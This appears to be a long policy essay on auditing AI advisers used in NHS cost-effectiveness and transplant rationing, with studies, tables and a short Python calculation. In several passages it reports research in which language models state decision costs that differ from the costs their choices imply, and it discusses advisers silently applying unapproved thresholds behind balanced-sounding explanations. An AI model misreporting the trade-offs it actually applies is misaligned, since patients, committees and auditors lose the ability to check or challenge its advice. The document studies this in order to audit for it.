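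Different models often gave different answers, and as a group they varied about as much as the physicians. But a hospital that uses only one model applies the same priorities to every patient, whereas a patient who disagrees with a doctor's priorities can ask for a second opinion. Four of the 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, were further from the physicians' average than nearly all the individual physicians were, mainly because they gave much less weight to patients' autonomy. This was hard to see in the models' explanations, which on average mentioned 86% of the values on each side of a dilemma before choosing a side. An even-handed explanation therefore doesn't mean that the decision was close.

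Chandak and colleagues calculated the priorities with the same kind of choice model an auditor would use, and ran two checks worth copying. They first tested whether wording affected the answers of three AI models. Repeating the original questions changed 3% of answers, paraphrasing them changed fewer than 9%, and reversing their ethical content changed 23%, which suggests that the models responded mostly to the substance. The second check tested the researchers' labels for the values each option served. When other physicians redid the labels, only 2 of the 12 AI models kept the same ranking of all four values. An auditor who works with pounds and QALYs has fewer labels to dispute, but someone still has to decide which patients count as severely ill.

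### Whether models report and follow their trade-offs

Asking an adviser what threshold it uses would be much simpler. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such answers can be trusted, using diagnostic errors instead of money. It gave GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout cases covering heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children.

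For each case, a model estimated the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The researchers then calculated which penalties for each outcome would best explain the decisions. For example, if missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring isn't an option, a doctor should diagnose the illness whenever its probability is above 20%. A model that diagnoses it only when the probability reaches 50% treats the two errors as equally bad.

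The researchers also asked the models what costs they used, both in general and in particular cases. The table shows how many of each model's decisions were consistent with its stated costs and with the costs inferred from its behaviour.

| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for the case | Costs inferred from behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
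| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |

The stated costs matched 24% to 60% of the models' decisions, and the inferred costs matched 61% to 82%. The inferred costs had an advantage because the researchers had fitted them to those same decisions, and for Llama the difference almost disappeared. But GPT-5 with minimal reasoning followed its stated policy only about a quarter of the time. The models generally overstated how much more weight they gave to a missed illness than to a false alarm.

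Without a probability in the prompt, some of the models deferred nearly every decision. When the prompt included one, even the model's own earlier estimate, the models deferred less often and became much more consistent. GPT-5 with high reasoning then made the choice that its inferred trade-offs implied in 99% to 100% of cases. In health rationing, an adviser that sees an ICER might similarly apply a different threshold from one that sees only the price and the trial results, so an auditor should test both.

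Telling a model which costs to use worked only partly. Yamin and colleagues put specific costs in the prompt and recalculated the costs implied by the model's decisions. The implied costs usually moved in the right direction, but often fell short of the target or overshot it. GPT-5 moved the wrong way in 12.5% of the settings with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning. The models still mostly followed a coherent policy, but it differed from the one in the prompt. The researchers could predict how much each prompt would improve the results quite accurately from the costs a model had actually adopted, and much less accurately from the costs in the prompt.

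*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, a follow-up by Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), examined AI advice on whether patients need emergency care. An earlier test had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, sent only 48% of clear emergencies to hospital, along with about 10% of other cases. Three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, caught at least 94% of emergencies with no special instructions, though they also sent more people who didn't need to go. All the models tested were good at ranking patients by risk, including GPT-5-mini, which ChatGPT Health reportedly used. The researchers therefore suspected that the service's main problem was how it weighed a missed emergency against an unnecessary visit.

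When researchers told GPT-5-mini to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times worse than an unnecessary visit, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without sending more non-emergency patients to emergency care. The weighting doesn't fully explain ChatGPT Health's missed emergencies, since it missed more than GPT-5-mini's probability estimates would predict at the same rate of false alarms. The researchers couldn't repeat the earlier test of ChatGPT Health because that version was no longer available. Eisai had a similar problem when NICE gave it only a read-only copy of the cost-effectiveness model used to appraise its dementia drug.

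GPT-5.4 followed the prescribed ratios closely even with minimal reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but too little, especially when the ratio was extreme. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted to the ratios with reasoning turned off. If cost-effectiveness thresholds worked the same way, an adviser told to use £15,000 per QALY might act as if the figure were £20,000, and one told to use £100,000 might act as if it were £70,000. Some of the improvement may come from an easier task, because the triage study had only one ratio to recover and the earlier study had two.

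Nobody has shown that these results, which concern how models weigh diagnostic errors, carry over to money. A model that weighs a missed emergency correctly may still misapply a price per QALY. But the results do show that writing a trade-off into an adviser's instructions doesn't guarantee that the adviser will apply it, so each model needs to be tested.

Training is another way to impose a trade-off. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four small models to reproduce 3,960 kidney decisions made by 132 people. One model, Qwen-3-14B, correctly predicted 58% of the same people's later choices before fine-tuning and 77% after, about as many as a simple decision tree. The models also learned to express indecision, but over 60% of their undecided answers came in cases where the person had made a choice. A health authority could train an adviser on its committee's past decisions in the same way.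 The adviser's trade-off would then come from identifiable people, but it would still not be stated as a figure, so the adviser would need the same audit.

### Auditing an adviser in practice

An audit should test the adviser as staff will use it, with the same model version, instructions, documents and reasoning setting. The auditor could adapt 240 cases from decisions the service faces, with ICERs from about £5,000 to £100,000 per QALY and more cases near any threshold the adviser is supposed to use. Presenting each case in three wordings, with the options in both orders, and running each version five times gives 7,200 answers. Waiting-list cases would have to vary theatre time instead of price.

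The auditor should fit the choice model to some of the cases and use it to predict the recommendations in the others. If the predictions are poor, the auditor should conclude that the adviser has no stable threshold, which is a reason not to deploy it for funding decisions. Reporting a single average threshold would hide this problem. The model should also include deferring and choosing at random as possible answers, because leaving them out would make an adviser that avoids every hard case look more decisive than it is.

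The auditor should then ask the adviser which threshold it applies and compare the answer with the measured one. Suppose the adviser says £30,000 but behaves as if the limit were £18,000. A patient group that trusted the stated figure would look for mistakes in the evidence on treatment A, when the obstacle was a threshold that nobody had approved. If the auditor publishes the measured figure, the group can challenge that threshold instead.

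The result holds only for the version tested. In the triage study, the weight that models gave to missed emergencies varied with the model and the amount of reasoning, and Yamin and colleagues found that clinicians could not easily have anticipated this variation. A supplier can change either one without any change visible to the user. The contract should therefore require the supplier to report every change, and the hospital should then rerun a set of cases that the supplier has never seen.

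## Stating the threshold in the advice

An audit may show that an adviser behaves as if the NHS should pay at most £18,000 for a QALY. Nobody can call that a fault unless someone has written down the threshold the adviser should use. Stating the threshold means that the adviser also prints it in its advice, where the committee, the company and patients can read it.

### What people can do with a printed number

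Under NICE's manual, committees should apply their views on good value as consistently as possible from one evaluation to the next. A stated threshold lets an outsider check whether an adviser does this. If the adviser rejected treatment A at £30,000 per QALY in March and backed a similar drug at £34,000 in June, someone would have to explain the difference. Without the numbers, the adviser might call the benefit "modest for the cost" in March and "worthwhile" in June, and nobody could tell whether it had applied the same standard.

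Stating the threshold also makes mistakes easier to find. Suppose the adviser reports that treatment A costs £12,000 more than current care, adds 0.4 QALYs and therefore fails a threshold of £25,000 per QALY. The manufacturer can reply that it has cut the price, or a patient group can reply that the benefit lasts longer than the adviser assumed. Each is disputing one figure, which the hospital can look up.

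When a threshold is stated, someone is also responsible for it. A critic who thinks NICE's range is too generous, as the York economists do, can take the argument to the ministers who set it. They couldn't do this with an implied threshold of £18,000 that emerged from a model's training, because nobody chose it.

Consistency has a drawback when the threshold is wrong. If the NHS gives up a QALY for every £15,000 it spends on new treatments, an adviser that always applies £25,000 will support all treatments costing between £15,000 and £25,000 per QALY, even though they do net harm. An inconsistent adviser would support only some of them. But correcting the consistent adviser's threshold once would fix every case.

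### Precision, discretion and gaming

The £30,000 figure for treatment A is a best estimate. If the health gain of 0.4 QALYs has a standard error of 0.05, and the uncertainty follows the usual bell curve, there is about a 5% chance that the true ICER is below £25,000 and an 87% chance that it is below £35,000. "Above the £25,000 threshold" accurately summarises the best estimate but gives a committee very little information, so the adviser should print both probabilities. It should also print the total cost, because NICE wants committees to be more certain as the cost to the NHS rises. Treatment A costs an extra £1.2 million for a hundred patients and £1.2 billion for a hundred thousand.

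A harder problem is that a committee could easily treat a limit stated by software as a cut-off, which NICE's range is not. A chair who wants to approve a drug at £33,000 has to explain why she is overruling the software, while a colleague who wants to refuse it can just cite the limit. The adviser can reduce this pressure by stating the whole range, giving no verdict on drugs that fall inside it, and listing what the committee still has to weigh. Some pressure will remain, but part of it is healthy, since NICE already expects committees to give reasons for approving drugs in that range.

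Companies can also aim at a published target. The maker of a drug that adds 0.4 QALYs knows that £10,000 is the highest extra cost that keeps it at the bottom of NICE's range. Modifiers strengthen this incentive because they work in steps. Patients' gains get no extra weight at an absolute shortfall of 11.9 QALYs, but at 12.0 the weight is 1.2 and the highest extra cost for the same drug rises to £12,000. A company therefore has good reason to search for survival data that would raise its patients' shortfall from 11.9 to 12.0. The adviser should flag any case close to a cut-off and show the result on both sides of it.

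Hiding the threshold would not prevent gaming for long. A company that submits ten drugs can work out the threshold from the ten verdicts, and one with access to the adviser can raise the price in small steps until the answer changes. A charity that cares about a single drug can do neither, so secrecy mostly keeps the threshold from the people with the fewest resources.

### The hospital administrator and the sick child

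The remaining objection is that people find it repugnant to see a price put on health, and may turn against anyone who does it openly. The classic evidence comes from *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000), which distinguishes two kinds of hard choice. A taboo trade-off weighs something a community holds sacred, such as a life, against money. A tragic trade-off is between two sacred things, such as the lives of two children.

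The researchers gave 228 people a story about Robert, who manages health care at a large hospital. In the taboo version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old, or spend the money on better equipment and on salaries to attract good doctors. In the tragic version, he had one liver for two dying boys. The story also varied in whether Robert decided quickly or after long thought, and in whether Johnny got the transplant. Each person read one of the eight versions and rated the decision on several seven-point scales, such as moral to immoral. The researchers combined the ratings into an outrage score.

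| Average outrage (1 to 7) | Johnny or the money | Johnny or another boy |
|---|---|---|
| Robert decided quickly | 3.23 | 4.37 |
| Robert thought long and hard | 4.48 | 3.18 |

Readers thought better of Robert for deliberating at length when he was choosing between two boys, but worse of him when he was choosing between a boy and money. In the choice involving money, their outrage was highest (5.71) when he deliberated at length and then kept the money, and lowest (1.51) when he saved Johnny straight away. It was 3.43 when he saved Johnny after long deliberation, even though he had done what they wanted. People who read about the choice involving money were also more willing afterwards to volunteer for an organ donation campaign, which the researchers interpreted as a way of cleansing themselves after contact with a forbidden idea.

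This is a problem for the case for stating the threshold. An adviser that shows its calculations is visibly weighing money against lives, and doing so at length. Based on these results, it might anger people even when it recommends the treatment.

The experiment is small, though, with fewer than 30 readers for each version, and it used only one story. Reactions also differ between people. In a companion experiment on buying and selling things such as votes, organs and adoption rights, left-liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, while libertarians showed hardly any outrage.

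The story also leaves out what the hospital's other patients would gain from better equipment and doctors. With a fixed budget, their health also depends on the choice, which makes it closer to the tragic version. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often accept taboo trade-offs once someone has reframed them as tragic or routine. Members of the public in NICE's workshops became more willing to accept such trade-offs once they learned that other patients would lose care.

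The adviser should state the health that other patients would lose alongside the cost. "Treatment A exceeds £25,000 per QALY" is likely to provoke the reaction that Robert got. "Treatment A would give each patient 0.4 QALYs, and at £25,000 per QALY the same money would give other patients 0.48" describes the choice better. This wording can also mislead, because it would calm people just as well if the savings went to shareholders, so a hospital should use it only where the money stays in a budget for other patients.

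In *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors* (Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues, 2025), a Dutch team looked for the same aversion with a different method. In two surveys, one on health insurance and one on organ transplant policy, they asked people to choose between policies that differed in features such as patient deaths and premiums. They then fitted the kind of choice model that an auditor would use on an AI adviser, but added a fixed penalty for any option that lets more patients die to save money. The model applies no penalty to spending money to save lives.

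Including the penalty explained people's choices better in both surveys, although some groups of respondents showed the aversion strongly and others not at all. In one survey, leaving it out made people appear willing to pay about 3.5 times as much to save a life. Much of that apparently high price per life was reluctance to make the trade at all. A language model trained on human writing could well have picked up this reluctance, so an auditor should try the same extra term before reporting an implied threshold. Otherwise, the figure may be far too high.

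Some writers conclude from the public's discomfort that rationing should stay implicit. But the experiments did not test how people react when they discover that someone hid a price from them.

### Lungs in the United States

Transplant services have had to state their trade-offs for years, because a computer ranks the patients each time somebody donates an organ. The formulas for lungs and livers show what happens after a health system writes its values into a public rule, but they don't include prices, so they can't test the use of a cost per QALY.

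Until 2005, American patients mostly received lungs in the order in which they had joined the list. The Lung Allocation Score replaced waiting time with two predictions: the number of days a patient would live in the next year without a transplant (W), and the number of days the patient would live in the first year after one (P). The formula took the benefit of a transplant, P − W, and subtracted W again to favour the most urgent cases:

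raw score = P − 2W

A patient who could expect to live 100 days without a transplant and 300 with one scored 300 − (2 × 100) = 100. One who could expect 250 and 350 scored 350 − (2 × 250) = −150, so the first patient had priority. The system then rescaled the results to run from 0 to 100. Anyone could see that a day of expected survival without a transplant had twice the weight of a day after surgery, and that the second year after surgery did not count. Deaths on the waiting list fell in the following years. More of the lungs went to people with pulmonary fibrosis, who tend to die quickly without a transplant, and fewer went to people with emphysema.

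People who could see the rules also challenged them. A separate system for children under 12 put them behind adults for adult lungs. In 2013 the parents of Sarah Murnaghan, a ten-year-old with cystic fibrosis, went to court, and a federal judge ordered the government to stop applying the age rule to her. The national transplant network then let doctors request exceptions for other young children. Sarah got her transplant that month. Whoever would otherwise have received those lungs was not represented in court, which is the usual weakness of appeals in rationing.

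In March 2023 the network brought in a new score, out of 100 points:

| What earns points | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 |
| Chance of surviving for five years after one | 25 |
| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Being hard to match (blood group, immune system, height) | 15 |
| Short distance and easy transport from the donor | 10 |
| Having once donated an organ while alive | 5 |

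The network's lung committee began by asking patients, donor families, doctors and others to compare goals two at a time. If someone says that urgency matters three times as much as easy transport, urgency gets 75% of the weight shared by those two goals and easy transport gets 25%. The method combines many such answers into a full set of weights. Analysts then simulated who would get lungs, and who would die waiting, under different weights. The committee, which kept minutes, considered the survey and simulation results and chose a set of weights itself. It asked the public to comment on the set and sent it to the network's board, which approved it in December 2021.

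Deaths on the waiting list fell again after the change, though the number of donors was also rising. Within months the network found, by monitoring actual transplants, that patients with blood group O, who can accept lungs only from group O donors, were getting fewer transplants than before. In September 2023 it gave them more of the points available for blood group. Publishing the 15 points for hard-to-match patients had not revealed the problem, which lay in how the formula distributed the points.

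### Livers in the United Kingdom

The UK's liver score shows how a formula can be public while its most important value judgement goes almost unnoticed. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* describes how, before 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation, offered each liver to a transplant centre and the centre chose the patient. NHS Blood and Transplant wanted a national list. A simulation compared ranking patients by need, by likely survival after surgery and by benefit, meaning the difference a transplant makes. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the list and gave the population the most years of life.

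The Transplant Benefit Score has ranked patients for most livers from brain-dead donors since March 2018. It uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, as *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* explains. From these it predicts how much of the next five years the patient would live through with this liver, and how much without it. The score is the difference. Two imaginary patients show what the five-year limit does:

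| Expected years of life | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| In the next five years, with a transplant | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| In the next five years, without one | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| **Score** | **1.2** | **1.8** |
| Over a whole lifetime, with a transplant | 32 | 13 |
| Over a whole lifetime, without one | 6 | 3 |
| **Lifetime gain** | **26** | **10** |

The older patient gets the liver, though the younger one would gain 16 more years from it. Older patients are more likely to die soon without a transplant, which raises their score. The younger patient's advantage comes almost entirely in the years after the fifth, which the formula leaves out. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* says the scheme should increase the years of life gained from donated livers, but a score that excludes those later years cannot reliably do that.

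In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations explained that the designers chose five years because no longer-term data were available at the start, and asked for a longer horizon now that the data exist. They also quoted a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues, which found that the predicted benefit rises with age. Some older patients who were too well to qualify for the waiting list would have outscored many younger people with severe disease.

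The evidence on outcomes is more mixed than the criticism suggests. After the score came in, livers moved from younger to older patients, but death rates on the list also became more equal across ages, so part of the shift helped people who had been dying more often. A summary on the Children's Liver Disease Foundation website reports that fewer patients died waiting in the first two years and that survival after transplants did not get worse. The gain is harder to see over a longer period. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, shows that 6% to 12% of patients died or became too ill for surgery within a year of joining the list, depending on the year they joined, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. One-year survival after a transplant had not changed significantly.

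The score also leaves out quality of life. One patient told the charities about itching so severe that it made sleep almost impossible and prevented work. Because the score counts only survival, it gives no points for relieving this. Patients with such conditions go on a separate list, which receives about one liver in ten, chosen at random.

PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties. Its second statement, *NLOS*, responds to the draft report of an official review in September 2025. The review linked these patients' long waits to the way the score treats age, and recommended that a revised scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable. It also recommended an appeals process, a tool for calculating scores, and measures of need that could include quality of life. The charity was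 dismayed that changes agreed under the existing scheme had still not been made after more than five years. NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians have since been studying how the recommendations would affect patients. The old score was still being used to rank patients when the October 2025 report came out.

Openness helped here because outside researchers could model the score and find the age effect. But it helped slowly, and patient groups still complained in 2025 that they could not tell how much weight each variable had. Readers of the lung score can see that being a child is worth up to 20 points, and can object to that. The liver score's coefficients come from a statistical model, and its contestable choices (counting only survival, and only over five years) look like technical details. A cost per QALY can also depend on contestable choices that look technical, such as the discount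 rate or the period the economic model covers, so an adviser that states its threshold should state these too.

### Writing the specification

Whoever commissions the adviser should fill in a short specification for each threshold before anyone uses it. For treatment A in a NICE technology appraisal, it might read like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Whose number | Ministers decided it, and NICE's manual publishes it |
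| Figure | £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY |
| Date | In the manual since 31 March 2026; last checked on a given day |
| Scope | Technology appraisals only |
| Modifiers | Severity weight of 1, 1.2 or 1.7, applied once, to the QALYs |
| Uncertainty | Chance that the ICER is below each end of the range; total cost to the NHS |
| Other value choices | Discount rate, period covered by the model, set of quality-of-life values |
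| Not for | NICE guidelines, ultra-rare diseases, waiting lists, decisions about one patient, payers outside the NHS |

An AI adviser should state the scope of each modifier as carefully as the scope of the threshold. NICE adds no severity weight in its ultra-rare disease programme because it has already considered severity in choosing which drugs enter the programme. NICE also warns in its manual that a severity weight is unlikely to suit diagnostic tests.

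A hospital that needs a threshold for a purpose outside NICE's scope should have its board adopt one and publish the decision. Borrowing NICE's range because it is famous would make it seem to have an authority it doesn't have for that purpose. The York estimate of £15,000 and the policy range mean different things, so the adviser can print both with separate labels.

### Leaving the arithmetic to code

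The language model can read the documents and find the extra cost and the health gain. A short program should do the rest, because it gives the same answer every time and an appellant can run it at home. This one, in the programming language Python, calculates net health benefit for treatment A at both ends of NICE's range, with and without a severity weight of 1.2:

```python
def net_health_benefit(extra_cost, qalys, threshold, weight=1):
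    return qalys * weight - extra_cost / threshold

for threshold in (25_000, 35_000):
    for weight in (1, 1.2):
        result = net_health_benefit(12_000, 0.4, threshold, weight)
        print(threshold, weight, round(result, 2))
```

At £25,000, the program prints a net health benefit of −0.08 without the weight and 0 with it. At £35,000, it prints 0.06 and 0.14. NICE asks for these four figures when a modifier applies. The program uses this measure because the same code also works for a cheaper, less effective treatment, where comparing ICERs gives the wrong answer.

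The severity weight of 1.2 turns 0.4 QALYs into 0.48, so the ICER falls from £30,000 to £12,000 ÷ 0.48, or £25,000. An adviser could get the same result by leaving the QALYs unweighted and raising the threshold from £25,000 to £30,000. Doing both counts severity twice, for a combined weight of 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. At the bottom of the range, the adviser would then calculate a net gain of 0.48 − 0.40 = 0.08 QALYs for Treatment A, when the correct figure is zero. The NHS might pay up to £14,400 for a benefit worth £12,000 under the rules.

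This mistake is easy to make. A company's submission may report an ICER of £25,000 that already includes the severity weight, and an adviser that misses the footnote about the weight will apply it again and get about £20,800. The specification should therefore require a label on every ICER showing whether it includes a weight.

An out-of-date range is probably a more likely error. NICE used £20,000 to £30,000 for many years, so most of a language model's training text about NICE uses the old figures. An adviser that relies on them will tell the committee that a drug at £23,000 per QALY needs further justification, although it is below the current range and NICE would normally recommend it. The adviser will place a drug at £32,000 above the range when it is inside the current one, and will place Treatment A, at £30,000, at the very top of the range instead of in the middle. All three errors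 disadvantage the patients who would get the drug. The old figures are still correct for NICE clinical guidelines, where an adviser that had learned only the new ones would err in the opposite direction.

### Testing whether the number does any work

An adviser can state a threshold and ignore it. A tester can detect this by repeating the case of treatment A with a single threshold each time, changing nothing else: £15,000, £25,000, £29,000, £31,000, £35,000 and £60,000. The adviser should find a net loss of health at the first three and a net gain at the others. If it still advises against treatment A at £60,000, it is deciding on some other basis. If its answer changes at about £40,000 instead of £30,000, it is following the threshold only loosely. Language models often followed instructions this loosely when researchers told them how to weigh diagnostic errors.

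The tester has to read the final recommendation as well as the program's output. A correct calculation does not stop a language model from writing a paragraph that contradicts it. Other faults need tests of their own:

| Test case | Correct response | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| An ICER of £32,000, first in an appraisal and then in a guideline | Inside the range, then above it | Wrong scope or date |
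| An ICER of £25,000 labelled as already weighted for severity | No further weight | Severity counted twice |
| Withdrawing treatment A, at a threshold of £25,000 | Net gain of 0.08 QALYs per patient | Ignoring the direction of the change |
| Two patients competing for one operating slot | Refusal to apply a cost per QALY | Use outside its scope |
| No threshold in the instructions | A statement that it has none | Filling the gap from memory |
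| A health gain with a wide margin of error | Probabilities at both ends of the range | False precision |

The hospital should run these tests before launch and after every change, even one that seems unrelated. In September 2019, when NHS Blood and Transplant updated its kidney and pancreas schemes, an unexpected and untested change to the liver scheme went live with them. The change altered how many patients appeared on the lists for named offers and stayed in place for eight days.

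### The four accountability questions

If the threshold comes from a body with authority over the decision, stating it makes clear who set the trade-off. For an NHS drug appraisal, ministers have that authority. If a supplier chose £25,000 because it sounded reasonable, printing the figure at least lets the hospital see that the system it bought applies someone else's policy.

The committee and the company can see the threshold in the advice, but the patients who would lose care will never read the advice on treatment A, so the hospital has to publish its thresholds somewhere they might look. If the drug's price is confidential, anyone who knows that treatment A has an ICER of £30,000 per QALY and adds 0.4 QALYs can multiply the two to work out the confidential extra cost of £12,000. The public version of the advice may therefore have to show only whether the drug falls below, within or above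 the threshold range.

Stating the threshold does most for accountability by letting appellants test and challenge the advice, provided they can run the adviser themselves as well as redo the arithmetic. They can then check whether the adviser uses the stated threshold.

Ministers answer for NICE's threshold range, the hospital for applying it to a particular decision, and the supplier for software that follows it. Each can correct only their own part, and a published rule may stay in force after everyone has lost confidence in it, as the liver score has. Rules can also change quickly. On 2 December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that, from the following week, children would get much higher priority for hearts from adult donors. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that children had been waiting five times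 longer than adults under a rule that put them behind adults in the queue, and that doctors and families had pressed for the change. A contract for an AI adviser should specify how many days the supplier has to put a new threshold into use, and who may suspend the adviser until then.

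## Leaving cost-effectiveness unmentioned

Doctors and families could campaign against the rule on children's hearts because they knew what the rule was. An AI adviser that never mentions cost-effectiveness gives its critics much less information to work with. Some hospitals may like that for bad reasons, but there is also a respectable argument, older than AI, that patients and doctors are better off when rationing stays unspoken.

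### Ignoring cost and weighing it silently

An AI adviser that doesn't mention cost may be ignoring it and recommending whatever helps the patient, or it may be weighing cost against benefit and leaving this out of its explanation.

An adviser that ignores cost will recommend treatment A because it adds 0.4 QALYs. If the NHS loses one QALY elsewhere for every £25,000 it spends, the £12,000 cost of treatment A takes 0.48 QALYs from other patients. If the price rose to £120,000, the adviser would still recommend treatment A, and other patients would lose 4.8 QALYs for the same gain of 0.4. The patient who receives treatment A benefits, but she could lose out later if she needs one of the services that lost money.

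An adviser that silently applies a threshold of £18,000 per QALY will recommend against treatment A. Other patients keep their 0.48 QALYs, but this patient loses 0.4 and doesn't find out why. If the advice says only that treatment A offers "limited benefit", her doctor will probably pass this on as a medical opinion. She then has no reason to appeal or to consider paying the £12,000 herself.

An adviser that doesn't mention cost-effectiveness can also mislead a committee. Suppose a committee believes that its adviser ignores cost, so it asks for a shortlist of worthwhile treatments and then applies NICE's range itself. If the adviser has already weighed cost and left out treatment A, the committee never considers it, even though its ICER of £30,000 is inside the range. Conversely, a committee that wrongly assumes its adviser has considered the price may approve treatment A at £120,000.

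### The case for implicit rationing

*A Theoretical Framework of Implicit Care Rationing*, a study of Australian care homes, describes rationing as explicit when it follows formal policies, such as a rule based on cost-effectiveness, and implicit when doctors decide case by case without a stated rule.

The American sociologist David Mechanic defended implicit rationing in the BMJ in 1995. He thought explicit rules were too rigid for medicine, where patients differ in what they need and want, and where a doctor often learns what will help only as treatment goes on. Suppose NICE has not ruled on treatment A, which costs £12,000 per patient, and a doctor has two patients who might have it. The average gain is 0.4 QALYs, but she can tell that one would gain 0.7 and the other 0.1. At £25,000 per QALY, a rule to treat both would cause a net loss of 0.16 QALYs, and a rule to treat neither would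 gain nothing. If she quietly treats only the first patient, the net gain is 0.22 QALYs.

Mechanic also cared about trust. Patients tell doctors more and follow advice better when they believe the doctor is on their side. A doctor who opens the conversation with a price limit may lose some of that trust.

The health economist Joanna Coast, also writing in the BMJ, argued in 1997 that being explicit about rationing can do harm. A patient who believes that nothing more can help her may come to terms with her illness. If she learns that a treatment exists and that the health service won't pay for it, she also has to live with knowing that someone denied her care. Coast pointed out that citizens may suffer too, if explicit rationing makes them take part in denying care to others.

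The broadest version of the argument comes from *Tragic Choices* (1978), by the American legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt. A society decides how much of a scarce good to provide and then who gets it. When lives depend on the result, either decision can conflict with values the society wants to keep, such as the belief that life has no price. Societies therefore often disguise the choice, for example by handing it to a body like a jury, which gives no reasons for its verdict, or by changing the method whenever its conflict with those values becomes too visible.

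Dialysis in the United States followed this pattern. In the 1960s, a committee in Seattle, most of whose members were not doctors, chose which patients would get one of the few machines, partly by judging their worth to the community. Press reports of its methods caused a scandal. In 1972 Congress extended Medicare to nearly everyone with kidney failure, which ended the selection of patients but left open what else the money could have bought.

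### Doyal's reply

The medical ethicist Len Doyal argued against Coast in the same BMJ debate. He held that people with equal needs should have an equal chance of care, and that nobody can check whether they do if the criteria are secret. A doctor who decides privately may unknowingly favour patients who are articulate, young, or like herself. Openness also lets voters see what a budget leaves out, so they can ask for a larger one.

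His argument works better against Mechanic than against Coast. Decision-makers with discretion can use it to help the patient who would gain 0.7 QALYs or the one who complains loudest, and outsiders can't tell which they did. Coast's point about distress is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on the decision being unfair. But it assumes that patients can't do anything useful with the knowledge. A refused patient may be able to correct a mistake in her records, get a second opinion or join a trial. It is also somewhat condescending for a health system to decide on her behalf that she would rather not know.

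Calabresi and Bobbitt knew that concealment also does harm, since a society that values honesty damages that value when it hides its choices. The Seattle case offers support both for and against concealment. The public hated seeing the committee's criteria, but it was right to abandon criteria of that sort, and they might have lasted much longer if nobody had reported them.

### Rationing at the bedside

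Doctors ration care themselves, regardless of the official rules. *Hidden bedside rationing in the Netherlands*, a survey of hospital physicians, cites three conditions for bedside rationing proposed by the American researchers Peter Ubel and Susan Goold. The doctor withholds, withdraws or fails to recommend a service that she believes is in the patient's best medical interests. She does so mainly for the financial benefit of another party, such as a health system. She also controls whether the patient gets the service.

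Samia Hurst and colleagues surveyed 656 doctors in Italy, Norway, Switzerland and the UK in the 2000s, and 56% said they rationed care. The usual reasons were a small expected benefit or a low chance of success, but about 70% also cited a patient being over 85. Doyal worried about this kind of criterion, and a public body would have to defend it if it appeared in a written rule.

Rationing is more common where money is scarcer. In *A survey of Ethiopian physicians' experiences of bedside rationing*, 99% of respondents said scarcity had forced them to make difficult choices, and 66% had restricted one patient's treatment so that someone else could benefit more. At some time, 95% had given up the treatment they thought best because the patient couldn't pay.

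These surveys measure how often doctors ration care better than how often they do so without telling the patient. A doctor who tells a patient that the hospital can't afford a scan is rationing openly, and a patient who can't pay for care usually knows that this is why they aren't getting it. The surveys also rely on doctors' own accounts, which probably understate how often doctors hide rationing, since few people like to admit to it.

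Not all doctors want this discretion. The cancer specialists in *Rationing cancer treatment*, a Norwegian interview study, all supported explicit criteria in principle, and one said that an oncologist could not selfishly demand a drug regardless of its cost per year of life. But they felt a duty to the patient in front of them, and they didn't fully trust the central body that applied the criteria.

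Explicit rules will probably never replace bedside rationing completely. According to a Nuffield Trust briefing quoted in *Priority Setting*, a 2017 commentary, following all of NICE's guidance in an area "would almost certainly be unaffordable". If the rules entitle patients to more care than the budget can buy, someone lower in the system has to refuse treatment without a rule. A commissioner judging an AI adviser's silence about cost-effectiveness therefore can't assume that doctors would explain everything.

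### When software is the silent party

Mechanic's argument about flexibility still partly holds. A language model can read a patient's notes and adjust its advice, which a fixed rule can't do. But it has only what somebody has written down, whereas a doctor can watch how the patient responds and change her mind. An AI adviser would also be just as flexible if it mentioned cost-effectiveness, for example by reporting that the first patient will probably gain 0.7 QALYs and the second 0.1, and giving the cost of treating each.

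The argument from trust is very weak when the adviser is an AI. A patient may forgive some unspoken rationing by a doctor who has looked after her for years and would fight for her if it mattered. Software has no such history with her, and she trusts it only because she trusts the doctor who uses it. If she learns that it was applying a price limit, she will blame the doctor, who may not have known either.

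Coast's argument holds up best, because bad news can be equally distressing whoever made the decision. Its weight depends on how often the adviser is wrong. Suppose a hospital refuses treatment A to 1,000 patients, and learning that cost was the reason lowers each patient's quality of life by 0.04 for three months, a total loss of 10 QALYs. Suppose also that the adviser underestimated the benefit for some of them, who would each gain 0.8 QALYs from treatment. Treating each of these patients would produce a net gain of 0.32 QALYs at £25,000 per QALY. If openness leads to 32 such mistakes being corrected among the 1,000 refusals, it does more good than harm. Audits have found that language models misjudge cases more often than that, but the distress could also be greater than this example assumes.

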